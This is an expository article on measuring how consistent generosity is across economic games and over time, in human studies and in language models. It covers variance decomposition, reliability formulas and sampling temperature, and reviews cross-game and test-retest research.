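# How consistent is generosity across games in people and in language models?

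## The games, and the kinds of consistency that can be measured

Economic games are short experiments in which people divide money under fixed rules. Mathematicians and economists devised the best-known ones between about 1950 and 1995 to test theories of conflict and bargaining. Psychologists and anthropologists later used them to measure generosity, and more recently researchers who study language models have done the same. The games are appealing because a player who wants to look generous has to give up money, as Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Economic Games*, whereas anybody can claim to be generous on a questionnaire.

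A player who receives $10 and gives $5 of it to a stranger will presumably give more than average in the next game too. How much more depends on the rules of that game and on the sense in which the player is consistent, because a player can be consistent in one sense and quite inconsistent in another.

### The rules

In the dictator game, the experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money (the endowment), and the dictator decides how much of it to pass to a second player, who has no say. With an endowment e and a gift g, the dictator ends with e − g and the recipient with g. A player who cared only about money would give nothing, but Thielmann and colleagues report that dictators give about 30% on average. Roughly a third give nothing, a third give something but less than half, and a third give half or more. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, dictators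 split the money evenly most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Thielmann and colleagues' breakdown.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split, and both players get their shares if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder refuses. Offers average about 40%. Responders hardly ever refuse 40% or more and almost always refuse less than 10%, so even a proposer with no interest in the other person's welfare has a good reason to offer something near half. Personality measures fit this reading, since traits that involve concern for others correlate much more strongly with dictators' gifts than with proposers' offers. Experimenters can also weaken the veto by degrees. In one variant, a refusal multiplies both shares by a number between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 0 gives the ordinary ultimatum game, while a multiplier of 1 makes the proposer in effect a dictator,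 because a refusal changes nothing. If a proposer offers half at 0 and nothing at 1, the offer of half was made to avoid a refusal.

The trust game has a sender and a receiver, usually with equal endowments, e. The sender passes on an amount g, the experimenter multiplies it (typically by three), and the receiver returns any part r of the result. With tripling, the sender ends with e − g + r and the receiver with e + 3g − r. Senders typically pass on half of what they have, and receivers return about 37% of the tripled sum. At those averages a dollar sent brings back $1.11, so sending is slightly profitable, and a selfish sender who is optimistic about strangers might send everything. The receiver moves last and doesn't have to guess how the sender will respond. The receiver's choice is therefore much like a dictator's, except that the receiver has a favour to return.

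Cox (2000) objected that the trust game alone tests several hypotheses at once, including that players do not care about each other's payoffs. To separate these motives, the economist James Cox added two control games, played by other people. According to EconPort's teaching page on the study, *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, 26 of 32 senders in the ordinary trust game passed on some of their $10, and 13 passed on all of it. In a control where the receiver could send nothing back, 19 of 30 senders still passed something on. In the other control, the experimenter gave receivers the same sums that receivers in the trust game had held. These receivers had no favour to repay, but 13 of 32 still gave their partner money. Comparing the amounts, Cox found evidence of trust among the senders and of repayment among the receivers, but a good part of the behaviour was plain giving.

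Different people played each of Cox's games, so the separation holds only for group averages. It can be made for an individual only if that person plays both games. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* uses this design, subtracting each participant's dictator gift from their trust-game transfer and counting the remainder as strategic investment.

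In the public goods game, each of N group members decides how much of an endowment e to pay into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m, a number between 1 and N, and divides it equally among all members, regardless of what each contributed. A member who contributes g ends with e − g + (m/N) × (total contributions). With four members and a doubled pot, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every member, so the group gains a net dollar while the contributor loses 50 cents. Contributions average about 40% of the endowment. Over repeated rounds, however, free-riding tends to take over and cooperation collapses, according to OECS.

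The prisoner's dilemma reduces this to two players and two options. In Thielmann and colleagues' example, both players get 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (7 against 5, or 3 against 1), yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. About 47% of players cooperate, but the rate in single studies ranges from 5% to 97%. A defector may be greedy or may just expect the other player to defect. Adding a third option, to withdraw for a fixed payoff, helps to distinguish these reasons. A player who defects in the ordinary game but withdraws when that is possible probably defected because they expected the other player to defect.

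Expectations about the other player affect the proposer's offer, the sender's transfer, the contribution to the pot and the choice to cooperate. They affect the dictator's gift and the receiver's return little or not at all. On these grounds, Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) argue in *Preferences and constraints* that games without a reply are particularly good at showing what people would do without constraints. They also warn that experimenters usually describe the games in abstract terms, so it is unclear which everyday situation a player has in mind.

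### Three things that can stay the same

When a group plays two games, or one game twice, a researcher can look for three kinds of consistency. Rank-order consistency means that those who give more than others on one occasion also do so on the other. Researchers measure it with a correlation across individuals, which is 1 when differences between people carry over perfectly, 0 when they do not carry over at all, and negative when they tend to reverse. Absolute consistency means that one individual gives nearly the same amount each time, and researchers measure it by the spread of that individual's answers. Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the group's average giving.

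Here are three invented groups of three players. Each player divides $10 on two occasions, and the amounts are listed in the same player order both times.

| Group | First occasion | Second occasion | Correlation | Does each player repeat the amount? | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1, $3, $5 | $4, $6, $8 | 1.00 | No, each gives $3 more | +$3 |
| B | $1, $3, $5 | $5, $3, $1 | −1.00 | Only the middle player | none |
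| C | $4, $5, $5 | $5, $5, $4 | −0.50 | Yes, within $1 | none |

Group B looks perfectly stable if we compare only averages, and group C looks unreliable if we compute only the correlation, even though no member of group C ever varies by more than a dollar. Group C's members give nearly the same amounts as one another, so there are few differences for a correlation to measure. The same problem would arise with a set of language models that all give half.

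Group A's pattern also appears in real data. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports a study that followed medical students for six years. Their average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, a large shift, but the correlation between first and last scores was 0.50, so the students' rank order was moderately stable.

Absolute consistency is hard to interpret across different games. Giving away a dollar costs the player a dollar in the dictator game but 50 cents in the public goods game above. A player who gives $5 in both gives up $5 in the first and $2.50 in the second, so the measure is best suited to one player repeating one game.

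### Splitting up the differences

To work out how well one game predicts another, write each score as a sum:

score = average + person + game + person-by-game + error

The average is taken over all people and all games. The person term is how much more or less someone gives than others do across games, and is the model's closest measure of general generosity. The game term is how much a game raises or lowers everybody's giving (offers in the ultimatum game are higher than gifts in the dictator game). The person-by-game term is how far someone's giving in a particular game departs from what the person and game terms predict. For example, someone may give nothing to strangers but still pay into every common pot. Error is whatever would differ if the same person played the same game again, such as a passing mood or a misread instruction.

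In an invented example with a $10 endowment, the variance between players is 4 for the person term, 3 for person-by-game and 3 for error, in squared dollars, for a total of 10. The game term shifts every player's score equally, so it doesn't affect any correlation. Two scores from different games share only the person term, so their correlation is that shared variance divided by the total, 4/10 = 0.40, which is close to what researchers have found among people. Two scores from the same game also share the person-by-game term, so their correlation is (4 + 3)/10 = 0.70.

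We can now predict what the player who gave $5 will do next. If the average gift in the dictator game is $3, this player gave $2 more than average. In a public goods game with an average of $4, the best guess for their contribution is $4 + 0.40 × $2 = $4.80. If they play the dictator game again, it is $3 + 0.70 × $2 = $4.40. The error in the $4.80 guess has a standard deviation of about $2.90, compared with $3.16 for a player we know nothing about, so on these numbers, knowing one gift does very little to help predict behavior in the next game.

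Several gifts tell more. In the average of four different games the person variance stays at 4, while the other two shrink to a quarter, for a total of 4 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 5.5. The reliability of that average as a measure of general giving, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the person term, is 4/5.5 = 0.73. The Spearman–Brown formula gets there directly. If single measurements correlate at r, the average of k of them has a reliability of

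k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

which for r = 0.40 and k = 4 is 1.6/2.2, or 0.73 again.

Repeating the same game averages out error but not a person's leaning in that game. After four rounds of the dictator game, the share of the variance in scores due to general giving is 4/(4 + 3 + 3/4) = 0.52, and more rounds cannot raise it above 4/7 = 0.57. If all four rounds are repeated, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.90, so the score is an excellent measure of giving in the dictator game even though it is a mediocre measure of generosity.

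Safra, Lettinga and colleagues (2022), in *Variability in repeated economic games*, estimated a share of this kind from real decisions. On each of ten days, 154 people played the sender in 16 trust games, rating from 1 to 9 how much they wanted to play with each simulated partner. Stable differences between people made up 0.11 of the variance, which the team interpreted as low reliability. But 0.11 is the reliability of a single rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of one day's 16 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.66, and the average of all 160 about 0.95. (The 0.66 is too high if people have trusting and distrustful days, because the formula assumes that ratings from the same day have nothing in common except the person.) With those reliabilities, using ten days of ratings instead of one should strengthen any link with another measure by only about a fifth. Safra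 and colleagues had expected a clear improvement in the link with a trust questionnaire, but found standardized slopes of 0.19 for the first day and 0.22 for all ten. The standard errors of 0.07 to 0.09 are too large for this difference to be conclusive, but it is about the size one would expect from the formula.

Personality researchers have found the same pattern. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that when people describe their behaviour at particular moments, stable differences between them account for 18% to 33% of the variance in the Big Five traits. An average of 20 such moments would have a reliability between 0.81 and 0.91. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* argues that both sides of an old debate in psychology could be right, because a person's single acts vary a great deal while their averages hold steady.

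Subtracting one game from another has the opposite effect to averaging. Subtracting a dictator gift from a trust-game transfer cancels the person term and leaves a variance of 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12, half of which is error. A researcher who uses the difference to isolate strategic sending therefore gets a noisier score, with a reliability of 0.50 compared with 0.70 for either game alone.

Published figures often depend on a correction for measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero. Researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example, this gives 0.40/√(0.70 × 0.70) = 0.57, which is again 4/7, the correlation that two error-free scores would show. The correction requires accurate reliabilities. If someone had estimated them at 0.35 each, the result would have been 1.14, which is impossible because a correlation cannot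 exceed 1. If the reliabilities come from a retest a year later, real change in people counts as error, and the corrected figure overstates how closely giving in the two games is related at any one time. The uncorrected 0.40 is still the relevant figure for predicting what somebody will actually do in the next game.

### When the player is a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to these probabilities (sampling).

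A model playing a dictator game with $10 might give the answer "5" a probability of 0.8 and the answer "3" a probability of 0.2. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before an answer is drawn, by raising each to the power 1/temperature and rescaling them to add up to 1. The model answers "5" in 80% of runs at temperature 1, 94% at 0.5 and 67% at 2, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. The seed is the number that starts the random draw, and the same seed gives the same answer if everything else is equal. The system prompt contains standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the user's message, such as to act as a cautious financial adviser.

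So the experimenter partly sets the spread of the answers. A person who gives $5 a hundred times running has shown absolute consistency. A model that does so at temperature zero has shown much less, because the 0.2 on "3" is still there and the setting hides it. (Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They draw at random many times on the way, and repeated runs are then the practical way to learn the odds of the final answer.)

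The sum from before needs more terms:

score = average + model + game + model-by-game + wording + model-by-wording + version + sampling

Wording is the effect that a change of phrasing has on all models alike, and model-by-wording is its additional effect on a particular model. Sampling takes the place of error. It has one advantage over error in people, who can remember their last answer and may repeat it just to be consistent, because a model that starts every run afresh has no memory of its last answer. Version covers the differences between separately trained models released under one product name. A researcher may treat two versions as one subject tested twice or as two subjects, and this choice decides whether a difference between them counts as change over time or as a difference between individuals.

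Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variance in squared dollars is 3 for model-by-game, 2 for model-by-wording and 1 for sampling, ignoring shifts that all models share and considering only one version of the model. An experimenter runs one dictator prompt on the model a hundred times. The standard error of the average, computed from the runs, is √(1/100), or 10 cents. But as an estimate of the model's general generosity, the average also includes the model's leaning in this game and its reaction to this wording, so the error is √(3 + 2 + 0.01), or about $2.24. More runs of the same prompt would barely reduce this error, because they shrink only the sampling term. If the experimenter instead spreads the hundred runs over four games, with five wordings of each game and five runs per wording, the error falls to √(3/4 + 2/20 + 1/100), or about 93 cents.

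Running a single model many times cannot produce a rank-order correlation, either. If the model plays the dictator game a hundred times and the public goods game a hundred times, the experimenter has two accurate averages, which make one point on a graph. Pairing each run of one game with a run of the other does not help, because the runs are independent draws. The model's generosity is the same in every run and contributes nothing to the variance, so the expected correlation is zero however generous the model is. Estimating a correlation across models requires many models. For a correlation of 0.40, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.82 with 10 models, from 0.01 to 0.69 with 25, and from 0.22 to 0.55 with 100. These intervals assume that the models are independent, but several releases from one company, trained on much the same data, are not.

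One way around the shortage is to have a single model play many people. In *Stick to your role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models each play 60 Tolkien characters or 50 well-known real people. In each role, the model held a short conversation about a neutral topic, such as chess or grammar, and then answered a 40-item questionnaire on values. In the most consistent model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the order of the personas correlated across topics at 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. These correlations compare personas played by the same model, so a high figure would mean that the model plays Gandalf as more benevolent than some other character whatever the conversation was about. It would not show how different models rank on these values.

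Kovač and colleagues also tested the models without any persona, and correlated each model's ranking of ten values between topics. Psychologists call this ipsative stability, and the same Mixtral model reached 0.84. This correlation can be calculated for a single model because it ranks values. If it ranked games instead, it would show whether a model always gives more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, which a stingy model could do as easily as a generous one.

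## Do generous people give in every game?

People who give more than others in one game tend to give more in other games too, but there are many exceptions. The best-known evidence comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*. They borrowed "phenotype", the biological term for an observable characteristic of an organism, to describe a general and lasting inclination to give up something of one's own to benefit others. Their results don't show whether people inherit this inclination or learn it.

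### The 2014 study

In the first part, 576 people made eight decisions in one-shot games, which the same players play together only once. Four of the decisions measured cooperation: the gift in a dictator game, the contribution in a public goods game, and the sender's transfer and the receiver's return in a trust game. The other four measured punishment and competition. Punishing means giving up money to reduce the earnings of someone who has been selfish. The competitive game was an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins.

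The four cooperation decisions correlated with one another at 0.41 on average, but punishment and competition had little correlation with them. A generous player was therefore not especially likely to pay to punish a selfish one, which is some evidence against theories in which altruism motivates both generosity and punishment.

The researchers summarized these correlations with factor analysis, a method that looks for a few unobserved quantities (factors) that could account for many correlations at once. With a single factor, the model for each decision is

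decision = loading × factor + remainder

where the decision and the factor are both in standard deviations from their averages. The loading is the correlation between the decision and the factor, and the remainders are unrelated to one another. Two decisions can then correlate only through the factor, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. If every pair correlates at exactly 0.41, each loading is √0.41 = 0.64. In real data the correlations differ from pair to pair, and the software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all of them. If some decisions go together but are unrelated to the rest, one factor can't reproduce the pattern and the analysis needs another.

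The four cooperation decisions loaded on one factor. A single inclination behind all four could produce this result, but so could several motives that each affect only some of the games. Suppose three unrelated motives, A, B and C, vary equally between people, and giving depends on A + B in one game, A + C in another and B + C in a third. Each pair of games shares one motive out of two, so every correlation is 0.50. A single factor with loadings of 0.71 reproduces these correlations perfectly, even though no motive affects all three games.

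A correlation of 0.4 means that one decision accounts for about 16% of the variance in another (0.4² = 0.16). If giving followed a bell curve and we picked two people at random, the one who gave more in one game would also give more in the other about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averages predict better than single decisions, so the person who gave more on average over four decisions would also give more over four others about 76% of the time.

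In the second part, the researchers asked 497 people for unpaid help, and those who cooperated more in the games also helped more. The same people ran the games and asked for the help, so a wish to please them could have increased both the giving and the helping. The 2014 paper also reported links between play and what people said about their moral values and about everyday cooperation such as paying taxes. Some of these links were quite weak. *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour* (Claessens, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) planned its sample size around a correlation of 0.15, or about 2% of the variance, which it took as the smallest significant correlation that the 2014 paper had found between play and cooperation outside the games.

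In the third part, 345 people played on two dates an average of 124 days apart, and their cooperation on the two dates correlated at 0.36. This figure is hard to interpret because many of them played different games on the two dates, so it reflects both the change of game and the passage of time. If everyone had switched games, we should compare it with the 0.41 correlation between different games on the same day, which would mean the link weakened by only about an eighth over four months. If everyone had repeated the same game, we should compare it with the correlation between two rounds of that game on one day. That correlation was 0.70 in the previous section's invented example, which would mean the link weakened by about half.

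### Other samples and other countries

*Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) looked for the same pattern in more than 7,000 people across Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Participants in all four countries played a dictator game and a public goods game.

| Country | People who played both games | Setting | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
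| United States | 582 | web survey of adults | 0.31 | 10% |
| Norway | 605 | online panel drawn from the population register | 0.22 | 5% |
| Austria | 320 | students in a laboratory | 0.13 | 2% |
| Sweden | 199 | students in a laboratory | 0.12 | 1% |

All four correlations are positive, and Reigstad and colleagues conclude that the phenotype exists in all four countries. That conclusion seems too strong for Sweden, where the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.25. We also can't tell whether Swedes and Austrians are less consistent than Americans or whether students in laboratories are less consistent than adults at home, because country and setting changed together.

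In Norway, 915 people also played a prisoner's dilemma about four months after the dictator game. Their choices in the two games correlated at only 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. The delay explains at most part of this, because cooperation correlated at only 0.12 with how much people shared in a dictator game with a threat of punishment, which was played in the same wave as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was also a yes-or-no choice, which carries less information than an amount of money, but splitting a bell-shaped variable in the middle only reduces a correlation by about a fifth. Weak incentives may have mattered more. The researchers drew one dictator and one recipient from the whole sample of 5,244, so a participant's decision had about one chance in 5,000 of costing them anything.

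In the Norwegian data, people who gave nothing in the first wave gave a fair amount the next time, though still less than the others. Reigstad and colleagues used the first wave to identify defectors (who gave nothing in either game), super-cooperators (who gave everything in both) and a group of cooperators in between. Four months later, average cooperation was about 30% of the maximum for defectors, 50% for cooperators and 60% for super-cooperators. The American data from 2014 show much the same pattern, with 21% for defectors.

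The same team calculated a stability score for each person in the Norwegian and American data, defined as 1 minus the absolute difference between the person's average giving on the two dates. About 71% of people scored above 0.67 and 7.5% scored below 0.33, which the team calls a high degree of stability. But the score measures absolute consistency and can be high by chance. If everyone gave a random share between nothing and everything on each date, 55% would still score above 0.67 and 11% below 0.33. If most people gave somewhere near half, even more would look stable without any lasting differences between them.

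The strongest evidence for consistency across games comes from Japan. In the American study, people made all eight decisions in one sitting, so a passing mood or a wish to appear consistent could have raised the correlations. Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, reduced this risk by leaving several months between any two of their five games, and still found strong consistency. The games were two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game, a dictator game and a faith game, in which a player chooses between a fixed sum and whatever a dictator decides to hand over.

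In *Prosocial Behavior Increases with Age across Five Economic Games*, Matsumoto, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) used a similar design with 408 Tokyo residents aged 20 to 59. They combined two prisoner's dilemmas, a larger group dilemma, a dictator game and the returns in a trust game into one score. Its reliability, estimated from how strongly the games correlate with one another (Cronbach's alpha), was 0.85. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between pairs of games, which is higher than the American figure even though months separated most of the games.

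One likely reason is that the Japanese scores contain less error. The dictator score was an average over seven decisions, and one of the prisoner's dilemma scores came from nine trials. In the previous section's invented example, removing all error raised the correlation between two games from 0.40 to 0.57, so less error could account for most of the gap between 0.41 and 0.53. The range of ages explains little of the gap. Older people gave more in every game, but the correlations of 0.15 to 0.28 between age and giving add only about 0.05 to the average correlation between games. Selection may also matter, because the analysis covers only those of the 564 starters who stayed for all five games.

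Concern for what others receive seems to be a large part of the common factor. In the Tokyo study, people who chose more generous splits of imaginary money on a questionnaire called the slider measure also had higher scores across the games, with a correlation of 0.66. Expectations seem to be involved too. Yamagishi and colleagues found that people's own behaviour across games was correlated with what they expected of other players. Brocklebank (2011), in *Personality predicts social preferences*, reports that 67 people's choices in 12 games and their answers to six questions about other players' choices all reflected a single dimension. The choices were also very stable over two weeks (0.84). So a person may contribute in game after game partly because they always expect other people to contribute.

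The separation between giving and punishing has held up better than any particular correlation. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* (2017) covers 15 games and finds two groups of decisions. Dictators' gifts, ultimatum offers, public goods contributions, charitable donations and both roles in the trust game correlated positively with one another. Paying to punish and refusing low offers formed a separate group, and correlations between the groups were mostly absent or negative. *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* (2021) reports the same two groups. Refusing low offers is therefore a poor measure of generosity, although some models of fairness treat both as signs of a concern for equality.

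Claessens and colleagues repeated most of the 2014 games with 897 New Zealanders and replaced the auction with a stag hunt, in which a group project pays off only if all four members contribute. They modelled the cooperation decisions and the stag hunt as one factor, which correlated at 0.16 with belief in climate change and at 0.10 with self-reported sacrifices for the environment. The team had planned to exclude anyone who failed a comprehension question about these games, but more than a third of participants had failed at least one, and excluding them would have left only 574 people. The main results were the same either way, but people who misunderstand a game do not always give deliberately.

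A person who gives to strangers might still favour their own group over outsiders. In *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 4,846 online workers to a yellow or a purple team. The workers moved a circle on the screen to show how close they felt to each team, then voted for a colour. The winning team earned more than the losing one, but nobody earned anything if neither colour had a large enough majority. Finally, each worker divided 40 cents between themselves and a stranger who had not taken part.

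Workers who gave more felt slightly closer to both their own team (a standardized slope of 0.06) and the other team (0.13). They were also a little more willing to vote for the other colour when it was ahead (0.05 early in the vote and 0.08 late). The phenotype seems to extend to outsiders, but the slopes are so small that knowing how much a worker gave barely helps predict how they will vote. The teams were also meaningless, so the result might not carry over to groups that people care about.

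### Types of player

In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) looked for types of player rather than placing everyone on a scale of generosity, as a correlation does. At a games fair in Barcelona, 541 visitors played between 13 and 18 rounds of two-player games, each time with a new partner and new payoffs. Both players got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got between 5 and 15 points and the cooperator between 0 and 10. The two amounts that varied determined which of four games the pair was playing.

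| Game | Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | Cooperation rate | Types who mostly cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | less than 10 | more than 5 | 80% | optimists, pessimists, trustful |
| Stag hunt | less than 10 | less than 5 | 46% | optimists, trustful |
| Snowdrift game | more than 10 | more than 5 | 40% | pessimists, trustful |
| Prisoner's dilemma | more than 10 | less than 5 | 29% | trustful |

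The team described each person by their cooperation rates in the four games and grouped similar people with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each person to the nearest of a chosen number of group averages, then updates the averages and repeats until the groups settle. Five groups fitted best. Optimists (20%) choose the action with the highest possible payoff, and pessimists (21%) choose the action with the better worst case. Envious players (30%) cooperate only in the part of the harmony game where a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector. Trustful players (17%) cooperate almost everywhere. The remaining 12% cooperate about half the time, whatever the payoffs.

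On this reading, only about one person in six cooperates in every game. Optimists and pessimists are just as consistent, but they follow a rule about their own payoffs. An optimist cooperates in the stag hunt and defects in the snowdrift game, and a pessimist does the reverse. A researcher who counted cooperation in these games as generosity would find each of them generous in one game and selfish in the other. The prisoner's dilemma is the only one of the four in which cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff. If trustful players nearly always cooperated there and the last group did so half the time, these two groups would account for about 23 percentage points of the 29% cooperation rate.

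These groups may not be separate types. They vanished when Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues shuffled the choices between people, and they still appeared when the team left out up to 55% of the players. These checks show that people's choices in different games are related and that the grouping doesn't depend on a few individuals. They don't show that there are gaps between the groups, because choices would also be related if people differed smoothly along two or three scales. Each person also made only 15 or 16 choices across four games. Someone who cooperated in three stag hunts out of four might have cooperated in two on another day and ended up in a different group. Each person played on only one occasion, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen.

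The types also fit the 2014 results. Peysakhovich and his colleagues used games in which giving usually costs the player money, and a trustful player would give a lot in all of them. The Barcelona games add situations in which a selfish person has good reasons to cooperate. In those situations, people differ in how they handle risk and whether they mind having less than the other player.

### When a model fits the group but not the person

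If people had one stable preference about sharing, a researcher could measure it in one game and use it to predict what the same person does in another. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tried this with a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In that model, a player's satisfaction with an outcome is

own money − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far the player is ahead)

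where α stands for envy and β for guilt. Seventy-two students played four games once each, in every role and without learning any results until the end. The analysis covers the 61 whose answers gave a clear value for both parameters.

The researchers measured guilt by asking each student to choose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other player and an equal split, which ranged from nothing each to £20 each. A student who accepts £8 each but not £7 each is indifferent at about £7.50, so 20 − 20β = 7.50 and β, the measure of guilt, is about 0.63. In their public goods game, each pound contributed cost the player 30p and narrowed the gap between the players by £1, so the model predicts that a student with β below 0.3 will contribute nothing. In the ultimatum game, offering one pound more costs £1 and narrows the gap by £2, so the model predicts that a student with β above 0.5 will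 offer half.

These predictions were close for the group as a whole but often wrong for individual students. The model predicted that the 20 students with a β below 0.3 would contribute nothing. Seventeen students contributed nothing, but only 7 of them were among those 20. Similarly, the model predicted that 33 students would offer an equal split in the ultimatum game, and 29 did, but only 18 of the 29 were among the 33. Students with a lower β offered half nearly as often (42% compared with 55%). If different people had played each game, as in many experiments, the researchers could not have detected this mismatch.

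This pattern reversed when students moved second in a prisoner's dilemma and the first player had cooperated. Students with more guilt were more likely to cooperate in return, with a correlation of 0.34, but the model predicted that 20 students would defect and 38 did. A model can therefore be right about individuals and wrong about the group, or the reverse.

The guilt measure correlated at only 0.13 with ultimatum offers, 0.13 with public goods contributions and 0.04 with cooperating as first mover. Cooperating in reply to cooperation correlated much more strongly with the same choices, at 0.49, 0.41 and 0.43. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different games bring out different motives, such as a dislike of being ahead, a wish to return favours and expectations about what others will do, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. However, the sample was only 61 people,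 so a correlation of 0.13 is compatible with anything from about −0.12 to 0.37. The guilt measure also comes from an unusual dictator game that offers only equal splits as an alternative to keeping everything.

The students were still more consistent than chance would predict. Nine of them offered half, cooperated as first mover, replied to cooperation with cooperation, and contributed at least half of their endowment. Eleven did none of these. If the four decisions had been unrelated, we would expect about 8 students in these two groups combined, instead of 20. But the other 41 students, two thirds of the sample, were generous in some decisions and not in others.

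Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, compared how people responded to other players' choices in public goods games and in simpler two-option dilemmas with matched incentives. People who cooperated more on average in one task also tended to do so in the other, and the researchers regard prosociality as an individual trait, comparable to risk aversion. But in 28% of responses, people clearly reversed the preference they had shown in the other task.

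## Testing the same people again after weeks or years

People who give more than others in a dictator game tend to do so again years later, but there are many exceptions. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues followed American online workers from 2015 to 2019 in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality* (2025). Giving in the dictator game correlated at 0.45 after two years and after four. If giving followed a bell curve, the more generous of two people would still be more generous four years later about 65% of the time. Choices in a prisoner's dilemma correlated less, at 0.33 after two years and 0.29 after four. Other studies, mostly with far fewer people, have found correlations from −0.15 to 0.69.

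### Retests from six weeks to six years

The American panel started with 1,009 people, and 397 remained in the sixth and last session. Frei and colleagues found no sign that selfish or generous people were especially likely to drop out. The stakes were small. People got $2 for a pair of surveys and could earn up to $3 more from all the decision tasks combined.

Besides playing the two games, everyone completed the slider measure, this time for real money. It consists of six decisions about how many points to allot to oneself and how many to a stranger. The score is an angle, the arctangent of (average for the stranger − 50) / (average for oneself − 50), so someone who allots an average of 80 points to themselves and 70 to the stranger scores 34°. These angles correlated at 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four, clearly higher than the correlations for either game.

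In *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, Chuang and Schechter (2015) found only three earlier studies that reported correlations between the same people's social preferences at different times, and only one of them had more than 100 participants. They suspected that the published correlations are too high, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up the result and journals are more likely to reject it.

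Their own data come from villages in Paraguay, where households took part in surveys and games in 2002, 2007, 2009 and 2010. In 2007 and 2009, villagers played four versions of the dictator game. The recipient was either a random household or one the dictator chose, and the dictator was either anonymous or identified. The endowment was roughly a day's wages, and the experimenters doubled whatever the dictator gave. None of the four versions showed any consistency between 2007 and 2009, with correlations of −0.11, 0.14, 0.05 and −0.12.

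These figures come from only 33 to 41 people, so they are very imprecise. For the anonymous game with a random recipient, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.40 to 0.21, which excludes the American 0.45 but not a weak positive correlation. A larger group of 103 villagers had been senders in a trust game in 2002. Their transfers correlated at 0.30 with their anonymous gifts to random households five years later, and at 0.35 with their gifts when the recipient would learn who gave them. It would be odd if people were consistent across two different games over five years but not in the same game over two, so the small sample probably gave a misleading result, at least in part.

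Survey answers were more stable in the same two villages over the same two years. Trust in people in the village correlated at 0.53, trust in close neighbours at 0.46 and trust in people in the world at 0.28. Chuang and Schechter call the survey measures extremely stable. That seems too strong, because answers to the same three questions correlated at only 0.14, 0.27 and 0.06 between 2002 and 2007. The surveys also asked mainly about trust and never about giving, so they don't show that a questionnaire would measure generosity better than a game does.

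Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014), in *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They observed the same people in rural Vietnam on four occasions between 2005 and 2011. On two occasions the villagers gave money and labour to public projects, including a bridge, and on the other two they took part in field experiments. Contributions on different occasions were positively and significantly correlated, and the team calls the correlation strong. The coefficients in Chuang and Schechter's review are 0.12 to 0.28, so one contribution accounts for between 1% and 8% of the variance in another. That is weak for predicting what a particular villager will do. But a much higher correlation would have been surprising, because the setting changed along with the date, and real contributions depend on many things besides generosity, such as how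 much use a household has for a bridge.

| Source | Interval | People | What they did | At stake | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | 4 years | 346 US online workers | dictator game | up to $3 for all tasks | 0.45 |
| Frei and colleagues | 4 years | 395 US online workers | prisoner's dilemma | up to $3 for all tasks | 0.29 |
| Frei and colleagues | 4 years | 397 US online workers | six slider decisions | up to $3 for all tasks | 0.58 |
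| Carlsson and colleagues | up to 6 years | 196 Vietnamese villagers | contributions in four settings | money and labour | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Chuang and Schechter | 2 years | 33 to 41 Paraguayan villagers | four dictator games | about a day's wages per game | −0.12 to 0.14 |
| Chuang and Schechter | 5 years | 103 Paraguayan villagers | trust game (sender), then dictator games | two thirds of a day's wages, then about a day's | 0.30 to 0.35 |
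| Study reviewed by Chuang and Schechter | 1 year | 22 German students | trust game | real money | 0.69 |
| Study reviewed by Chuang and Schechter | 3 months | 40 German students | altruism games and prisoner's dilemmas | real money | −0.15 to 0.56 |

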